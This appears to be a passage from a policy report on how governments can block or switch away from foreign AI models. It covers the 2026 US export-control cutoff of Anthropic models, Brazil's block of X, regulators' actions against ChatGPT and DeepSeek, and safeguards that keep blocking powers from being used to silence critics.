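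A narrow measure is usually better than a broad one for the same reason. Blocking answers about doses would deal with the methotrexate problem, and the clinic could still use the app to translate leaflets and write letters. It also helps if the app can switch models easily. Cornelißen advises companies to build their products so that they can switch by changing only the settings, and to rehearse the switch once. A hospital's rehearsal should include the same test questions about medicines, because the replacement may make the same mistake.

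### When the exporter stops supply

An importing country can lose access to a model because of a decision by the exporting country's government. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the US government barred all foreign nationals from using it and the related Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reports that the Commerce Department relied on export controls, and that the order covered foreigners living in the United States as well as people abroad. It also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees. *Anthropic cuts access to AI models over US 'national security' order* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the company said it had to disable both models for every customer to comply.

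South Korean government bodies and companies took part in Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected organisations access to its models so they could find weaknesses in their software. The order threatened that work, according to *U.S. Export Controls on Anthropic's AI Model Disrupt South Korea's Cybersecurity Collaboration*, an entry in the OECD's incident monitor. The entry classes the episode as a hazard because nobody had reported actual harm.

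DW reports that Washington lifted the controls on 30 June and that Anthropic said Fable 5 would be available worldwide the next day. The interruption lasted less than three weeks, and Fable 5 was so new that few hospitals or banks can have come to rely on it. The same order against a model that clinics had used for two years would do far more damage.

The episode changed how South Korean officials talk about dependence on foreign models. Nam (2026), in *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty*, reported calls for the country to build its own models and to use its position in chip manufacturing as leverage. In August, Ha Jung-woo, vice chairman of the presidential council on AI strategy, warned that such controls could return at any time. He also acknowledged doubts about the government's programme to build a national model, and said the government should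 review whether the programme was still viable (Nam (2026), in *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*).

Few importing countries could build a leading model, and hardly any have a chip industry like South Korea's to bargain with. A cheaper precaution is to keep a model with published weights on a server in the country. It would probably be weaker than the best hosted model, but neither a foreign government nor a developer could switch it off. Having this backup would also make the country's threat to block a foreign model more credible, because hospitals would still have a model to use.

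### Whether a power to block brings cooperation

The threat of a block might make a developer with no presence in the country cooperate before the government blocks its model. For this to work, the developer has to value the country's users, expect the government to act, and prefer meeting the government's demands to leaving the market.

The clearest evidence that blocking a foreign service can make its owner comply comes from Brazil's block of X, a social network. X closed its Brazilian office in August 2024 during a dispute over court orders to suspend accounts. The Supreme Court told it to name a legal representative, and when it did not, a judge ordered internet providers on 30 August to block the site. X then named a representative, suspended the accounts and paid 28.6 million reais (about 5 million dollars) in fines. The court restored access on 8 October, after 39 days. The court had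 also taken money from the Brazilian accounts of X and of Starlink, another of Elon Musk's companies, so the block was not the only pressure. X complied even though a change in its hosting had briefly let many Brazilians back onto the site in September.

AI companies have behaved similarly in some cases. OpenAI had no office in the EU when Italy acted against ChatGPT in 2023, but within a month it had added privacy information, a way to object to the use of personal data for training, and an age check. X negotiated with Malaysia and Indonesia over Grok. In each of these cases, the authority had set conditions the company could meet.

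DeepSeek is the main counterexample, because it removed its app from the Italian stores rather than accept the Italian authorities' jurisdiction. TikTok complied with India's ban at once, but five years later it had still not been allowed back. The ban followed a deadly border clash with China, which no change to the app could have settled. A block gives a company a reason to cooperate only if cooperating will get the block lifted.

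Size is a more serious problem for the clinic's country. Brazil has more than 200 million people and Indonesia about 280 million. Malaysia's case suggests that a country need not be that large, since it has about 35 million people and got its meeting with X even faster than Indonesia got its written commitment. But Malaysia acted during a worldwide scandal and one day after Indonesia. A country of five million that blocked a chatbot alone over a dosing error might hear nothing from the developer. Trajano wants the Southeast Asian states to agree on common expectations and enforcement, partly because separate national bans leave people unprotected wherever safeguards are weakest. A joint block would also give small members some of Indonesia's influence.

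The few known cases are mostly public fights between large states and famous companies, so we should be careful about drawing conclusions from them. If a private warning works and the developer quietly fixes the fault, nobody outside hears about it. It also rarely makes the news when a developer ignores a small country and the country gives up.

The developer's home government may also object. Trajano mentions a row between the United States and Britain over Grok, and AsiaOne's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that large European fines on American technology companies had annoyed President Trump. A country that depends on American aid or trade might decide that stopping one chatbot is not worth a dispute. An order to the local app company is less likely to provoke one, because it applies to a domestic business and need not mention the developer.

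A government can also use the power to block chatbots to silence its critics. People ask chatbots about elections and corruption as well as medicines, and the equipment used to block a dangerous app can also block a newspaper's website. The law can reduce this danger by requiring each order to state the harm and the evidence publicly, expire after a fixed period and be open to challenge in court. These requirements would also help developers fix the problem. If the order for the methotrexate error listed the test questions and the error rate required to lift the block, the developer would know what to fix, and the contact point could check the repair before restoring access.
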